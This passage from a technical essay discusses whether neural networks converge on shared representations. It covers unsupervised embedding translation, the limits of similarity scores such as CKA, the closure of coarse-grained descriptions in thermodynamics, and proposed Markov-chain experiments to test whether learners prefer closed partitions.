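A text encoder turns a passage into a list of numbers, and different encoders produce lists that can't be compared directly. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator between two encoders using different texts for each, so it had no matched pairs to learn from. They trained it to produce lists that were statistically similar to the other encoder's, preserve the similarities between texts, and recover the original list when translated back.

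On new texts from the same source, the translated list was closer to the correct list than to any of the 8,191 others between 82% and 100% of the time. This would be impossible if the encoders arranged texts in unrelated ways. But three of the encoders, E5, GTE and Stella, use the same underlying network, BERT, and matching between pairs of these worked at least 99% of the time without translation.

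Medical records were much harder to match, with accuracy ranging from 1% to 100%. GTE and Stella again matched perfectly. When translating from the encoder GTR to E5, accuracy fell from 84% to 1%, although the average similarity between the translated and correct lists barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. The records are probably so alike that a translation good enough to find the right topic can't pick out the right record. That would fit the results for pictures and captions, where agreement was also coarse.

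The translation can be very simple. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) groups each encoder's lists into clusters and matches clusters across encoders by how similar each is to the other clusters from its own encoder. It then fits a map that is close to a rotation and refines it. It performed as well as or better than Jha and colleagues' translator, with 60,000 texts instead of two million. Cifuentes's theory predicts a linear map of this kind for models trained on similar data. However, both translators assume that the two sets of texts come from the same kind of source.

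The evidence so far supports a modest form of convergence. Vision and language models agree about broad categories far more than expected by chance. Models of the same kind also agree about many finer distinctions, but vision and language models mostly don't, and nobody has shown that further scaling will close this gap.

### Why similarity doesn't measure closure

None of these scores depends on the order of the inputs, whereas closure depends entirely on it. If two networks process each frame of a video separately, shuffling the frames for both networks leaves their score unchanged.

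Suppose two networks observe the two-molecule gas and both record only whether the left chamber is empty. Their features are identical, but the feature they share isn't closed. If one network instead records only the position of the first molecule and the other records only the position of the second, both features are closed, but they are independent, so the CKA between them is zero.

Two networks can even get a low score when they contain the same information. Suppose both contain the same two independent features, which are equally large in the first network, while in the second one feature is ten times larger than the other. Their CKA is 0.71. Testing for a linear map between the networks avoids this problem, but the test would succeed just as well if the features weren't closed.

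### Shared data or a shared world

The way people select and record data may explain even coarse agreement more simply than the structure of the world does. People decide what to photograph and write about, and they build cameras for the light that human eyes can see. A vision model and a language model may both separate cars from trees because people photograph and describe them as different things. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect this kind of broad agreement from overlapping internet data. Adding more internet data can't settle which explanation is right, because people selected that data too.

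A simulation could distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher would build two worlds with different rules of change and record each with two programs that select different moments to keep. The researcher would then train separate networks on each of the four sets of recordings to predict what happens next, and compare the networks on one common set of scenes.

If agreement comes from the world, networks trained on the same world should agree even when different programs made the recordings. If it comes from selection, networks whose recordings came from the same program should agree even when their worlds differ. A test would need individual scenes in the two worlds to look alike, so that only the dynamics differed. It would also need equal amounts of data and equal noise, because Umar and Laio (2026), whose work Kutlu describes, found in a controlled setting that both affect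 how well networks align.

### Is coarse-graining up to the observer?

A deeper objection is that observers choose their coarse descriptions even in thermodynamics, the standard example of a natural coarse description. Boltzmann's entropy depends on the number of microscopic states that fit a macroscopic state. In classical physics, positions and velocities vary continuously, so infinitely many fit. To count them, a physicist has to divide the possibilities into cells, and classical mechanics doesn't fix the size of the cells.

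The growth of entropy also depends on the description. An entropy calculated from the exact probabilities of the microscopic states stays constant, and only a coarse-grained version can grow. Temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a box full of light can both have a temperature. The objection is that if physics doesn't determine the coarse description even in thermodynamics, networks that agree may have converged only on the scale and interests of the people who supplied their data.

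The size of the cells matters less than the choice of which macroscopic states to distinguish, because halving every cell adds the same amount to the entropy of every macroscopic state and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Closure constrains the choice of states. Anyone who is given the micro-process, the coarse-graining and the time step can calculate the closure gap. An observer of the toy gas can choose to record only whether the left chamber is empty, but the gas's dynamics and the time step determine whether that record is closed.

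Closure allows temperature to have a different microscopic basis in different systems. It requires only that each system's macroscopic variables predict their own future as accurately as its microscopic details would.

The objection still has some force because someone has to specify the micro-process, and whether a real gas has a closed description depends on how much detail they include. In Shalizi and Moore's example of argon, knowing the present internal energy leaves 4.4 bits of uncertainty about the energy a millisecond later, because the gas exchanges energy with its surroundings. If the micro-process treats these exchanges as random, the energy may be closed. If it includes every molecule of the surroundings and follows classical mechanics, the full state determines the next energy exactly, so the lumping gap is 4.4 bits.

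Even with the micro-process fixed, closure doesn't determine which of many closed levels a learner will use. A learner with a particular goal may also do better with a description that isn't closed. For example, the machine in the section on approximate lumpability is busy, idle or stalled. An engineer who only has to restart it after a stall needs to know whether it is stalled now. No record that merges exactly two of the three states is closed, so a closed record that identifies stalls must also separate busy from idle, a distinction that never affects what the engineer does.

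The engineer can manage with an unclosed record because they can look at the machine again at the next tick. Closure matters more to a learner that must predict many steps ahead without new observations.

### A test with known closed levels

The first three-state chain from the section on exact lumpability could show whether learners prefer closed descriptions. There are three ways to divide its states into two blocks, and all are closed except the division into {a} and {b, c}.

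A researcher could assign thousands of pictures to each state and show a new one at every tick. Networks of several designs would use a bottleneck to reduce each picture to one of two codes, and would learn to predict their own next code. An ideal predictor would group the states into {a, c} and {b}. This partition is closed, but learning it wouldn't show that networks favor closed partitions, because it also gives the most information about the next block.

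A more revealing test requires the bottleneck to use one value a quarter of the time and the other three quarters. Only two partitions fit: {a} and {b, c}, or {a, b} and {c}. An ideal JEPA would learn the first, as noted earlier. If trained networks learned the second, something other than predictive power, such as a preference for closure, would have to explain it.

For each network, the researcher would check which partition its code matches and then measure the closure gap, using the chain's true state as the micro-state. The gap should be zero for the two closed partitions and about 0.03 bits for the other, a difference that would be easy to detect with 100,000 ticks of data. Running the same check on untrained networks would show whether the architecture or the pictures bias the code toward one partition before any training.

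The researcher could also change the goal so that the networks predict only whether the next state is c. The best two-valued code would then be {a, b} and {c}, even without the restriction on how often each value occurs. If the networks switched to this code, the result would show that a goal can determine which closed level a learner uses.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Riechers and colleagues trained two architectures on one process and found the same geometry in both. That geometry encoded the full state of an ideal observer, so the experiment didn't test which coarser level each network would learn. *Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions* varied the amount of coarse structure in the process, but its reported results are for transformers.

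Shi and colleagues trained many small models on data with known structure but no dynamics. Some were linear autoencoders, which compress data and reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met the set standard for agreement in neighbours or distances at any finite sample size. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, agreement was reliable with 4,096 or more examples. In another experiment, models trained on two different objectives ended up with the same ordering of all the distances among eight test inputs, but the distances themselves differed. Training choices can therefore make learners differ even when their data come from the same source, so a test of closure should vary the objective and the weight decay as well as the architecture.
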